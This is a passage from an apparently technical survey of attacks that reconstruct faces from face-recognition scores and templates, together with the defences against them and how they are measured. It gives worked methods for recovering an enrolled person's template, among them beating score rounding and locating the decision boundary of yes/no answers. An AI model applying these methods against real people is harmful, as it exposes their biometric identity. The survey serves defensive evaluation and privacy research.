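Some papers report how much a reconstruction differs from a real photo instead of counting successes. The simplest measures compare pixels or local image structure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, notes that an imperfect picture can still preserve someone's identity, while a high structural similarity score may come mostly from the background. For example, if badge photos were taken against the same wall, a reconstruction could score high against the wrong employee's photo.

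Comparing the reconstruction's template with that of a real photo avoids much of this problem, provided the extractor is independent of the attack. Eigenface reconstructions, for example, scored much higher on the attacked network than on a different one.

Two attacks can also have the same average cosine but differ in how many of their reconstructions a system accepts. Suppose the system accepts cosines above 0.45. One attack produces two images with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, and another produces two at 0.5. Both attacks average 0.5, but the system accepts only one image from the first and both from the second.

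Any of these measures needs a baseline. *SoK* recommends reporting how much a reconstruction improves on what the attacker could have achieved from prior knowledge alone. For faces, a useful baseline is the stranger's public photo that scores highest as the target, and MIRROR was tested against this baseline. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the result came from information about the enrolled person and how much from the generator's training on faces in general.

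A realistic picture is not evidence of success, because it may show the wrong person. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes attacks on DecoyFace, a protection scheme that substitutes another person's appearance. One attack produced images that looked like faces but showed the decoy, and they failed verification.

### Acceptance by a recognition system

The natural way to test an impersonation image is to submit it to a recognition system. In *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint*, Dong, Miao and colleagues (2022) measured success as the share of reconstructions that score above the threshold for a chosen false match rate (FMR). They set the threshold using comparisons between real photos, so the attack could not influence it.

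The result still depends on what the system compares the image with. Dong and colleagues call the comparison type I if it uses the same photo that produced the stolen template, and type II if it uses a different photo of the same person. The system can also use the same extractor that produced the template or a different one, which gives four cases.

| Photo in the comparison | Extractor | What a pass shows |
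|---|---|---|
| same | same | The attack came close enough to the template it was aiming at. |
| different | same | The match doesn't depend on the details of one photo. |
| same | different | The match doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one extractor. |
| different | different | The image can pass at another service where the person enrolled separately. |

The first case is the easiest for the attacker. It is the right test of whether the image can break into the attacked system, because that system's gallery contains exactly that template, but it is poor evidence that the image looks like the person. The last case is better evidence of a likeness because the image has to match a new photo under a new set of measurements, but it is still not proof.

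The Amazon results in the previous section belong to the first case, while the LFW results for eigenface reconstructions cover both cases with a different photo.

Dong and colleagues' own attack starts from a stolen template and searches the inputs of a StyleGAN generator. On LFW, 98.0% of its reconstructions passed the same-photo test at an FMR of 0.1%. Rates this high make it hard to distinguish good attacks from mediocre ones. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) reports a newer template inversion method that passed 99.4% of same-photo tests and 81.7% of different-photo tests at the same FMR. Removing the part that supplies facial attributes lowered the different-photo rate to 46.6% but the same-photo rate only to 95.1%, so same-photo results alone would have made that part seem unimportant.

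Reconstructions can also be tested by identification, which means searching a gallery with each one and checking whether the right person ranks first. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) did this with a gallery of 994 photos. The right person ranked first 96.6% of the time when the gallery held the photo that had been reconstructed, and 92.8% when it held a different photo of that person. These figures don't show how many reconstructions would pass a threshold, because the right person can rank first with a low score if everyone else's is lower.

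Whether a reconstruction counts as a success can depend on the threshold. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) accepted a reconstruction if a separate face recognition model gave it a cosine of about 0.11 or more with the target, the threshold at which false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The extractors in the previous section needed cosines of 0.52 to 0.55 for an FMR of one in a million. An image with a cosine of 0.2 would pass at the first threshold but fail at the stricter ones.

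A lenient threshold is easier to pass, so failing it is more informative than failing a strict one. George and colleagues tested general image encoders that had not been trained to recognise faces, and found them robust to template inversion even with a lenient threshold. But they warn that failed inversions don't prove privacy, because the outcome depends on the attacker's generator and computing power.

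Smith and colleagues show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on its settings. With a different loss function and a learning rate ten times higher, the accuracy of the PPA attack on an undefended FaceScrub classifier rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, as measured by an ordinary second classifier. The reconstructions' FaceNet templates also moved closer to those of the real photos, so the gain was probably not just an effect of the evaluator. A low success rate in a security report may therefore mean only that the testers didn't tune their attack.

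### Identifying an unknown person

The tests so far assume that the researcher knows whose face to expect, but someone who steals a gallery without its names doesn't know this. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who has a template, can run the extractor that made it, and wants to know whose it is. The attacker reconstructs a face, submits it to another recognition system that has the person enrolled, and chooses by eye from the matches. The attack succeeds only if the system returns the right person and the attacker picks them from the matches.

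Wenger and colleagues compared four reconstruction methods. The 2021 eigenface method of Razzhigaev and colleagues, applied here to stolen templates, was the most successful. On the researchers' own recognition models, at least 80% of its reconstructions produced a list of matches that included the right person, whether the list was short or long and with up to 5,000 people enrolled. The next best method reached 40%, and only with fewer than 50 people enrolled.

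The commercial services gave very different results. Wenger and colleagues enrolled 5,000 people in Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition and requested up to five matches per reconstruction. Even with the eigenface method, the right person was among the matches less than 5% of the time on either service. Five random names would include the right person 0.1% of the time, so a success rate of a few percent would still be well above chance. But for some methods, up to 85% of searches returned only wrong people.

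An attacker who trusts a wrong match may accuse or harass someone whose template was never stolen. On Rekognition, 77% of the eigenface method's wrong matches were to a person whom the service had also matched with other reconstructions. Wenger and colleagues think this happens because the reconstruction process adds similar noise to every image.

In the second step, 200 participants saw reconstructions alongside the five closest matches from the researchers' own models and marked any they thought showed the same person. With the eigenface method, they were right 50% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The abstract's claim that re-identification is up to four times more likely than chance is based on the upper quartile of accuracy, 85%. Average accuracy was 2.5 times chance.

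Participants also judged their own accuracy poorly. They expressed some confidence in 94% of their answers for Vec2Face, a method that makes cleaner pictures, and in 85% for the eigenface method, although they correctly matched the eigenface images more often. An attacker may therefore be more confident about a sharp, natural-looking face but misidentify it more often.

Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives a rough estimate for the whole attack. If people pick the right face from a commercial service's matches as often as they did in the study, the chance of identifying someone is below 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. With the researchers' own models, it is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. Today's attacks may do better than the commercial figure, but the 2026 success rate against Amazon can't replace it, because that test targeted a known person and used the photo already enrolled.

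### An average face or a training photo

A reconstruction can pass every test of likeness and still not be a photo from the training set. Shokri and colleagues object to model inversion on this basis in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They studied membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They argue that inversion can neither do this nor recover any particular record, and that at best it produces an average of the features that characterise a class.

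The first example is the 2014 warfarin model. The link between genes and dose also holds for people who were not in the study. Inversion predicted genetic markers almost as well for them as for patients in the training data, with a difference of about 4%. Most of what inversion revealed about a patient therefore came from this general link, and leaving that patient's record out of the training data would not have prevented it.

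The second example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a classifier trained on it, the results showed no recognisable object. The truck image was at best vaguely similar to the average of all the trucks, and the average of a class of varied pictures doesn't resemble any of them.

A face classifier, however, has one class per person. All the photos in Ana's class show Ana, so their average can look like her even if it matches no single photo. Shokri and colleagues accept this themselves, writing that a human can recognise the person from the average. The warfarin argument doesn't apply to faces either, because an attacker can't work out what Ana looks like from general facts about people, and a classifier trained without her photos would reveal nothing about her.

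The objection does rule out some claims. The 2015 line-ups, for instance, used photos from outside the training set, so researchers couldn't have used them to tell whether the attack had copied a training photo. To show that an attack recovers a particular photo, researchers would have to find that its output is closer to Ana's training photos than to other photos of her taken under similar conditions.

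The distinction also depends on how an operator organises its photos. If a classifier has one class for "staff" and another for "visitors", inversion may produce a blend that resembles no employee. If the classifier is trained on a single badge photo per person, the average of Ana's class is her badge photo. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes an exception to the class-average objection for severely overfitted models in which the training sample is the whole class.

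## Limiting what the answers reveal

An operator can reduce leakage without changing the model by restricting what the service reveals. It can round the scores, withhold them, answer only yes or no, or limit how often anyone can query the service. These measures work only against attackers who can query the model but don't have a copy of it. An attacker with a copy can compute exact scores, and Fredrikson and colleagues saw no obvious way to make those scores less precise without making the model less useful.

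### Rounding the scores

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regression, the model that had given the clearest faces. They reran the query-only attack with the probabilities rounded to steps between 0.001 and 0.1. With a step of 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and with a step of 0.1 it produced no image. They concluded that rounded scores could remain useful while resisting reconstruction, but they had not tried to adapt the attack to the rounding.

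The attack failed because it estimates slopes from very small changes. Suppose brightening one pixel raises Ana's probability from 0.0312 to 0.0316. Rounded to the nearest 0.001, the score goes from 0.031 to 0.032, so the attacker still sees a rise, though an exaggerated one. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, the score is 0.03 both times, so the slope appears to be zero. Coarser rounding makes more of the 10,304 slopes appear to be zero.

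Starting from a blank image makes the problem worse. If the classifier divides its probability evenly among 40 people for that image, Ana gets 2.5%. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, her score is zero, and it stays there until her probability reaches 5%. Changing a single pixel is unlikely to raise it that much, so the score doesn't show which changes help. This is probably why the search returned an empty image.

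In 2001 the BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a common interface for biometric software, recommended that products return only rounded match scores, to stop attackers from following small improvements in the score. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, overcame the rounding by modifying the hill-climbing search.

A small change to the image alters a rounded score only when the underlying score is close to a rounding threshold. Adler's program therefore brought the score close to a threshold before each test. It divided the face into quarters and added just enough noise to one quarter to lower the rounded score by one step. A small improvement in the opposite quarter could then raise the score again. The program kept the improvement and removed the noise.

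Adler tried this on five faces with commercial software, using three levels of rounding, and converted the scores into an estimated probability that two images show the same person. In a representative example, the probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, 0.997 with moderate rounding and 0.978 with the coarsest. Every run, even with almost no rounding, took 135,000 comparisons. That is about nine times as many as the 2003 attack, but the increase doesn't measure how much extra work rounding makes for an attacker.

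The coarsest rounding did provide some protection. Adler acknowledged that the resulting image would not have passed a system set to an FMR of 1%, a lenient setting. Adler expected a longer search with more eigenfaces to do better, but didn't test one. The experiment shows that moderate rounding fails against an adapted search, but not how well very coarse rounding works.

The 2004 and 2015 results are compatible. When an attack estimates a gradient by changing one pixel at a time, rounding hides the effect of each small change. It doesn't hide the effect of larger changes or the exact point at which the rounded score jumps, and an adapted search can use both. The 2015 test shows only that rounding stopped one particular attack, so it doesn't establish that a rounding level of 0.05 is safe for classifiers. Some classifiers are vulnerable even when they return only a name.

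### Why rounding hardly affects the equation method

Rounding gives even less protection against an attacker who treats each similarity score as a linear equation in the entries of the template. Cosines rounded to the nearest 0.01 are wrong by at most 0.005, and typically by about 0.003. If the attacker's 100 images have templates at right angles to one another, the errors combine to about √100 × 0.003, or 0.03. The cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true template is then roughly

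cos θ ≈ m² / √(m² + e²)

where m is the length of the part of the template that the scores measure and e is the combined error. In the earlier example with the 100 best directions, m was 0.64. An error of 0.03 lowers the cosine from 0.640 to 0.639. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 makes the error ten times larger, but the cosine is still about 0.58, above the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 for an FMR of one in a million.

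This estimate treats rounding errors as random and assumes that the attacker has the right extractor and converts the template into an image perfectly, so a real attack has less margin for error. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect dropping a few decimal places to help much. It should also check how much its rounding changes the underlying cosine, because a displayed scale from 0 to 100 may stretch some parts of the range and compress others.

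A service can also add random noise to the scores it returns. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, but warn that it may make recognition less accurate. If the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and average the answers to reduce the noise. The service can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same image.

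Withholding every score below the threshold should hinder reconstruction more than rounding the scores. The equation method relies on comparisons with faces that are not Ana's, and their cosines with her template are mostly close to zero. A service that reports scores only for matches would return almost none of these scores. Hill climbing would also have to start from a face that already matched. In the published tests of the equation method, the attacker received every score, so the tests don't show how well withholding low scores would work.

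Rounding scores and withholding low ones both take information away from legitimate customers. If cosine scores are rounded to steps of 0.1, a customer can set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 but not 0.54. If low scores are withheld, a guard can't tell whether an employee narrowly missed a match because of bad light or looks nothing like the enrolled photo.

### Encrypting the stored templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A face recognition system can use it to compare two encrypted templates and obtain an encrypted score. Someone who steals the gallery but not the key can't read the templates. However, the encryption doesn't protect the scores once somebody decrypts them.

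In the designs that Bassit and colleagues studied, the service provider decrypts each score before comparing it with the threshold, because comparing under encryption takes much longer. The provider needed a median of 50 to 192 scores to recover a template that passed, depending on the threshold and on rounding.

Some encryption schemes handle only whole numbers, so the system has to round the template entries before encrypting them. Bassit and colleagues tested two ways of rounding the entries, one of which also rounded the scores to steps of 0.001. The table gives the number of recovered templates that passed as a percentage of the number of genuine photos that passed, with ranges covering the two methods.

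| Scores used | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98–99% | 98% | 68–70% |
| 512 | 99% | 98% | 75–77% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 85–86% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 99% | 91–92% |

With 400 unrounded scores, the figure was 100% at every threshold. Rounding therefore made a substantial difference only at the strictest threshold, and using more scores made up for most of that difference. Rounding also obscured personal details in the recovered templates. A program that guesses gender was right about 77% of the time on templates recovered from 512 rounded scores, compared with 90% on the originals. Some reconstructed faces had different hair or looked younger than the person.

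An operator can't fix such a leak by issuing a new template, the way it could fix a leaked password by issuing a new one. The stolen template still describes Ana's face, so it remains close to any new one made by the same extractor.

Other forms of encryption may have a similar weakness. Some systems use the face itself to lock a secret key, with an error-correcting code to tolerate small differences between photos. In *Reconstruction of source images from quantized biometric match score data*, Adler suggests that the distance to the nearest valid code word could serve as a match score and guide hill climbing, but does not test this.

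Bassit and colleagues recommend keeping the scores encrypted and revealing only the final decision. Newer designs can do this, but they need more computation.

### Answering only yes or no

A yes-or-no answer is the coarsest possible rounding of a confidence score, and it changes only at the threshold. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) showed in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* that knowing where the answer changes can be enough to recover the whole template.

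In a system that uses distance, the accepted templates fill a ball around Ana's stored template, with a radius equal to the threshold distance. The attacker first submits other people's templates until one falls inside the ball, then picks a point in a random direction from it, far enough away to lie outside. The attacker finds where the answer changes from yes to no by repeatedly testing the midpoint between an accepted and a rejected point. Twenty halvings locate the change to within about a millionth of the distance between the first two points.

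Every point found in this way is equally far from Ana's template, so enough of them determine the centre of the ball. In two dimensions, three points are enough. Suppose they are (1.6, 0.8), (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.8). The centre is equally far from the first two, so its first coordinate is halfway between theirs, at 0.6. Being equally far from the first and third gives

−3.2x − 1.6y + 3.2 = −1.2x − 3.6y + 3.6

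which simplifies to y = x + 0.2. The centre is therefore (0.6, 0.8). The calculation doesn't use the radius, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to solve for the centre.

A template of 512 numbers requires 513 points. On average, the first match takes 1/FMR attempts, so the total is

20 × 513 + 1/FMR = 10,260 + 1/FMR

This gives 10,360 attempts at an FMR of 1% and 11,260 at 0.1%, the averages that Rahimi and colleagues report. At stricter settings, the main obstacle becomes finding the first match, which would take a million attempts on average at an FMR of one in a million.

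Rahimi and colleagues tested the method on 300 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, using templates from ArcFace and FaceNet. The squared distance between the recovered and true templates was below 0.0001. With the same number of attempts, the simpler method of averaging every stranger's template that the system accepted left a squared distance of 0.30 to 0.49. The accepted templates were not spread evenly around the true template, so their average was off-centre.

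They then turned the recovered templates into face images and submitted them to recognition systems. The columns show the system's FMR and which extractor produced the stolen template. In the last two rows, the systems used the other extractor for the comparison.

| Photo and extractor in the comparison | ArcFace, 1% | ArcFace, 0.1% | FaceNet, 1% | FaceNet, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photo, same extractor | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
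| Different photo, same extractor | 96% | 77% | 99% | 95% |
| Same photo, different extractor | 85% | 69% | 80% | 49% |
| Different photo, different extractor | 80% | 55% | 65% | 34% |

These figures are all within three percentage points of the same team's results with squared-distance scores. Hiding the scores raised the number of attempts from 513 to more than 10,000 but hardly changed the result. Both FMRs are lenient, and the test measures impersonation, not whether people recognise the faces.

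The method also depends on access that an ordinary service doesn't give. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers as a template, for example by controlling the camera's software. A service that accepts only photos computes the templates itself. Many extractors scale every template to length 1, and most of the templates the attack tests don't have that length, so no photo could produce them with such an extractor. The study doesn't show whether a version limited to photos would work, or how many attempts it would need. An assessor should check whether any part of the system accepts templates from outside, including connections meant only for the operator's own cameras.

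Replacing scores with yes-or-no answers hurts legitimate users more than rounding the scores does, because customers can't choose their own threshold and investigators can't rank possible matches for human review. Kim, Paik and colleagues also argue that withholding scores may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, a question discussed in *Judging a deployed system and its legal duties*.

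### Limiting attempts

The attacks differ so much in the number of queries they need that a limit can stop some completely and leave others almost unaffected.

| Attack | Answer it needs | Queries for one person | Depends on earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation method on Amazon's service, 2026 | similarity scores | 100 | no |
| SMILE, on a classifier | all class probabilities | 3,500 | only the last 1,000 |
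| Rahimi and colleagues | yes or no, for submitted templates | 10,360–11,260 | yes |
| Eigenface search, 2025 | similarity scores | 40,000 | yes |
| BREP-MI, on a classifier | names | about 60,000 | yes |
| Adler, 2004 | rounded match scores | 135,000 | yes |

In Kim and colleagues' 2026 comparison, attacks that search step by step using similarity scores needed at least 4,000 queries. A limit of a few hundred queries per enrolled person would stop every attack in the table except the first.

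NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limits failed attempts to log in with a face or fingerprint. After five failed attempts in a row, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must switch off biometric login. If the system meets the requirements for detecting fakes such as printed photos, the limits rise to 10 and 100. NIST requires such detection for face recognition, so the higher limits usually apply to faces. It also requires a false match rate (FMR) of at most one in 10,000.

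These limits are a strong defence against the yes-or-no attack. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a stranger has only about a 1% chance of finding a first match within 100 attempts. But after that first match, a counter of consecutive failures gives little protection, because the halving steps produce a mixture of acceptances and rejections, and NIST advises resetting the counter after each success. An operator should therefore also limit the total number of attempts against each person.

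The limits are less effective against the equation method, because the 2026 attack used exactly 100 attempts. The 30-second delays would add about 45 minutes. In the Amazon tests, a limit of 50 attempts would have made a large difference only at threshold 99. A login that returns no scores doesn't have this problem, so the attempt limit matters most when a service also reveals scores.

This method also depends less on time. Bassit and colleagues note that an attacker can collect a batch of scores each time the attempt counter resets, because each score stays valid until the stored template changes. A daily limit slows the attack but does not cap the total number of scores the attacker can collect.

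Gallery searches need a different kind of limit from logins. When someone logs in as Ana, each failure counts against her account. In a search, nobody claims to be Ana and an unknown face is an ordinary result, so the operator can't count failures this way. If the service returns scores for everyone in the gallery, 100 searches provide 100 measurements of every enrolled person. The operator therefore has to limit each customer's queries, which is difficult if an honest customer sends thousands a day.

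Lockouts also let an attacker shut Ana out by repeatedly failing to log in as her until the system disables her login. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests checking for automated attempts, imposing waiting times that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and using signals such as location. It also requires operators to offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. Ana may need that alternative even when nobody is attacking her account, because a change in her appearance or poor lighting can cause many failures in a row.

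### Controlling who can query and who sees the scores

Kim and colleagues point out that hiding scores from customers doesn't hide them from insiders, such as developers who can read the raw responses. Scores can also leak through logs. If an operator returns only yes or no but logs every submitted image with its score, anyone who can read the log has a set of equations they could use to try to reconstruct the enrolled face. Deleting the scores after each decision removes this risk but makes errors harder to investigate.

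Access control can also make it harder for an attacker to submit prepared images or templates. When the comparison takes place on a central server, NIST requires the system to authenticate the camera or device before it captures a face, and to protect its connection to the server. NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's own device where possible, because a central server is more open to large attacks. These measures reduce flexibility, since a customer can't freely choose its cameras and a user may have to enrol again on a new phone.

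### Detecting related queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack by comparing each query with earlier ones, which researchers call stateful detection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the service stores a summary of each query and, if a new query is too similar to a stored one, rejects it or bans the account.

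A busy service would need too much storage and computing power to keep and compare full images. *Blacklight* (2020) replaces each image with a set of short fingerprints, calculated with a function that is hard to reverse. Two nearly identical images share almost all their fingerprints, so the service can find them quickly. This should work very well against the 2015 query-only attack, because each step of that attack submits about 20,600 images that differ from one another by a single pixel. A search that uses a face generator may be harder to catch, since its images can differ throughout.

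Flagging queries for similarity alone causes false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of surveillance video, in which successive frames look almost the same. A camera at an office door has a similar problem, because the same people stand in front of it every morning.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check. When an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, the class probabilities form a pattern over time that the researchers do not expect in ordinary video frames. Their system finds groups of similar queries, then looks for the pattern within them. It detected all the attacks in their main test and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with as many as 42% for other recent detectors.

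Even a 6% false alarm rate may be too high. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the system would flag about 60 harmless sequences for every attack. If it blocks queries automatically, those false alarms would lock out honest users. The detection rates also may not carry over to face reconstruction. The attacks in the test used the answers much as hill climbing does, but they were trying to make a classifier mislabel an image.

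Lee and colleagues note that detectors that examine each account separately can miss an attack spread over several accounts. Comparing queries across all customers avoids this, but requires the service to keep some record of every face submitted.

Queries fixed in advance are the hardest to detect. The equation method's 100 faces aren't near-copies of one another, and none depends on an earlier answer, so the two checks that Lee and colleagues use have little to detect. Kim and colleagues sent all 100 faces in a single batch in 2025.

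The operator can still count failed matches against each account. If 100 different faces fail to match Ana's account in a short time, that is suspicious however ordinary each face looks. If the same set of images is tried against several enrolled people, that would be another warning sign. A gallery search has no claimed identity to count against, so 100 unknown faces may just be 100 visitors.

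## Changing the model so that its scores reveal less

Hiding or rounding scores doesn't help against someone who has a copy of the model. A developer can instead change the model so that even its exact scores and gradients reveal less about the enrolled people. This means changing how the network learns from the staff photos in a classifier, or choosing or training a different feature extractor in a gallery system.

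Unless stated otherwise, attack accuracies for classifiers in this section come from the disputed test in which a second classifier judges the reconstructions. They show how a defence changes the result of that test, but not how many people a human would recognise from the reconstructions.

### How the main defences for classifiers work

Some defences try to limit how much of a photo passes through the network. Mutual Information Defense (MID) adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

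loss = recognition error + λ × I(X; Z)

Here X is the photo, Z is the network's internal representation of it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z narrows down what X could be. The penalty should lead the network to keep the information needed to identify Ana and discard the rest. BiDO (Bilateral Dependency Optimization) penalises a different measure of dependence between the photo and the inner layers. It also rewards dependence between the inner layers and the outputs, to protect recognition accuracy.

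TL-DMI reduces the number of weights that learn from the private staff photos. The developer takes a network already trained on public images, freezes its early layers and trains only the deeper ones on the staff photos.

Negative label smoothing (NegLS) changes the targets that the network is trained to match. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. With n people and a setting α, label smoothing changes these to 1 − α + α/n for the right person and α/n for each of the others. NegLS uses a negative α. If α is −0.05 and there are three people, the targets for a photo of Ana are about 1.033 for her and −0.017 each for Ben and Chloe. No probability can reach those values, so training keeps pushing the network towards greater certainty. The classifier becomes systematically overconfident, which makes its scores a poor guide for an attack that adjusts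 an image to raise them.

RoLSS removes a skip connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input x to its output F(x), only in the network's last stage. This reduces the slope through the block from 1 + F′(x) to F′(x). If F′(x) is 0.1, the slope falls from 1.1 to 0.1, which weakens the signal an attacker receives from the score. A milder version, RoLSS-SSF, shrinks the shortcut instead of removing it.

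The comparison below also includes Trap-MID and MIDRE. Trap-MID plants a hidden pattern for each person that the classifier accepts as that person, to draw attacks towards the pattern instead of the face. MIDRE erases random patches of the training photos.

### What an adapted attack recovers

Smith and colleagues tested these defences against an attacker with full model access. They ran the PPA attack both with its standard settings and with the new loss functions and higher learning rate described earlier. One of the new loss functions uses the defence's negative label smoothing. The slope for Ana's raw output is p − q, where p is her current probability and q is the target. With the usual target of 1, the slope shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, but with a target of 1.05 its size never falls below 0.05, so the search keeps moving even on an overconfident classifier.

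The table shows the results for a ResNet-152 network trained on the 530 people in FaceScrub. The adapted figures come from whichever version of the attack did best. In the last column, an adversarially trained classifier, rather than an ordinary one, judged the reconstructions.

| Defence | Recognition accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Adapted attack, adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
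| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 55.2% |

NegLS looked like the best defence under the standard attack but ranked in the middle under the adapted one. Its developers had tried a higher learning rate and the plain version of the new loss function separately, but not together. When compared using FaceNet templates, the adapted attack's reconstructions were about as close to the real photos as the standard attack's reconstructions from the undefended model, which supports the lower ranking.

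The adapted attack was least accurate against TL-DMI, but TL-DMI nearly doubled the recognition error rate, from 5.7% to 10.9%. MID did best among the defences that kept recognition accuracy close to the undefended model's. On CelebA, though, the adapted attack was more accurate against MID (78.1%) than against the undefended model (69.5%). RoLSS cut the attack's accuracy on CelebA to 7.2%, but the defended classifier recognised only 53.7% of real photos, compared with 84.5% without the defence.

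Any loss of recognition accuracy can make a defence look better than it is, because a classifier that has learned less about faces also leaks less. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured this effect by stopping the training of an undefended model early. Recognition accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 91.7%, and the standard attack's accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 63.4%. With BiDO, recognition accuracy was 92.8% in their tests and the attack's accuracy was 78.0%. Stopping training early therefore gave more protection than BiDO, with recognition accuracy about one percentage point lower.

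### Blocked gradients and remaining information

A reconstruction can fail because the model no longer contains the necessary information, or because the attacker's search can't find it. NegLS and RoLSS are designed to hinder the search. When Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients of a NegLS classifier under the standard attack, the outlines of eyes, nose and mouth were still visible, although the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time.

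The same changes to another attack, IF-GMI, raised its accuracy from 8.7% to 53.2% against NegLS, from 51.2% to 54.6% against RoLSS and from 34.0% to 39.9% against RoLSS-SSF, but not against any of the other defences in the table. NegLS, RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF all work by disrupting gradients, which suggests that at least part of their protection came from obstructing the search.

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are meant to reduce the information itself. Torp and colleagues checked this with the dependence measure that BiDO penalises. In the first layer they measured, its value was 71.7 without a defence, 71.5 with MID, 71.7 with TL-DMI and 73.7 with BiDO. When they changed BiDO's settings so that the measure fell to 2.2, the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. The measure therefore doesn't explain whatever protection these methods provide.

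In another test, the researchers deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training photo before training. The attack still reached 59.2%, close to the 63.4% it reached against the early-stopped model with similar recognition accuracy. The remaining pixels were evidently enough for the classifier to learn which kind of face belonged to each name, and the attacker's generator could fill in the missing detail. An operator therefore can't assume that cropping or masking badge photos will prevent an attacker from reconstructing a likeness.

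A third test is less convincing. Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photos, so that the network could only memorise which name went with each photo, and the attack failed. They conclude that memorisation doesn't cause leakage. But shuffling also put photos of many different people under each name, so the attack had no typical face to reconstruct.

### Storing the model with fewer bits

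Quantisation stores a network's weights and internal activity with fewer bits, usually to save memory and computing time. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and a 4-bit number can take only 16. As with rounded scores, a slight change in the original number usually leaves the stored value the same, so the slope of the stored value with respect to the original is zero almost everywhere.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tested the full-access attack PLG-MI on two palmprint classifiers stored in 8 bits. The gradient was zero for one, and the software couldn't compute a gradient for the other. This doesn't show that 8-bit storage removed the information the attack exploits, because an attacker can treat the rounding as a smooth function when computing gradients, as developers do when they train quantised networks, or use an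 attack that needs no gradients from the model.

Liu and Zhu used attacks of the latter kind for their main comparison. Their method goes beyond plain rounding by giving more bits to the layers that matter most for recognition, then adjusting the rounding to regain accuracy without letting different people's features move further apart. With a 4-bit palmprint classifier, the success rate of RLB-MI, the reinforcement-learning attack, fell from 54% to 26%, but recognition accuracy also fell from 99.0% to 96.6%, more than tripling the errors. Combining a 4.5-bit iris classifier with a defence that alters the returned probabilities lowered the success rate of BREP-MI from 63% to 37% and recognition accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%.

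Because these attacks don't need the model's gradients, blocked gradients can't explain the drop. The search may still have become harder in other ways, and Liu and Zhu acknowledge that lower success can reflect missing information, a harder search or both. They counted a reconstruction only if both the attacked model and an independent evaluator recognised it as the right person, so their figures depend partly on the disputed test. The effect of 4-bit storage also differed markedly between types of biometric data and between networks, so the palm and iris results don't predict how much a quantised face classifier would leak.

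### The claimed trade-off with robustness

Torp and colleagues offer a different explanation of why some defences work. A classifier can recognise Ana by features that people can see, such as the shape of her jaw, or by faint patterns that distinguish her photos but mean nothing to a viewer. A tiny, deliberate change to an image can erase or imitate these patterns, so researchers call them non-robust features. If a classifier relies on them, a reconstruction built from its scores will contain less of what makes Ana recognisable to people, but the classifier will also be easier to fool with altered images.

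They tested the idea on 18 models, either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. A formula based mainly on how well each model withstood small image changes predicted attack accuracy with a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The same formula had a fit of only 0.32 on 32 other models that Smith and colleagues examined. They then used adapted attacks and the adversarially trained judge, and refitted the formula to 16 models with the original defences. The refitted formula had a fit of 0.74 on the 32 new models, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. Robustness is therefore a useful warning sign, but too imprecise to replace an attack test.

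The exact trade-off is even less certain. Torp and colleagues estimated that lowering attack accuracy by one percentage point reduces accuracy on altered images by 0.3 to 5.4 points, depending on the size of the alteration. In the refitted formula, the effect for the smallest alterations reversed.

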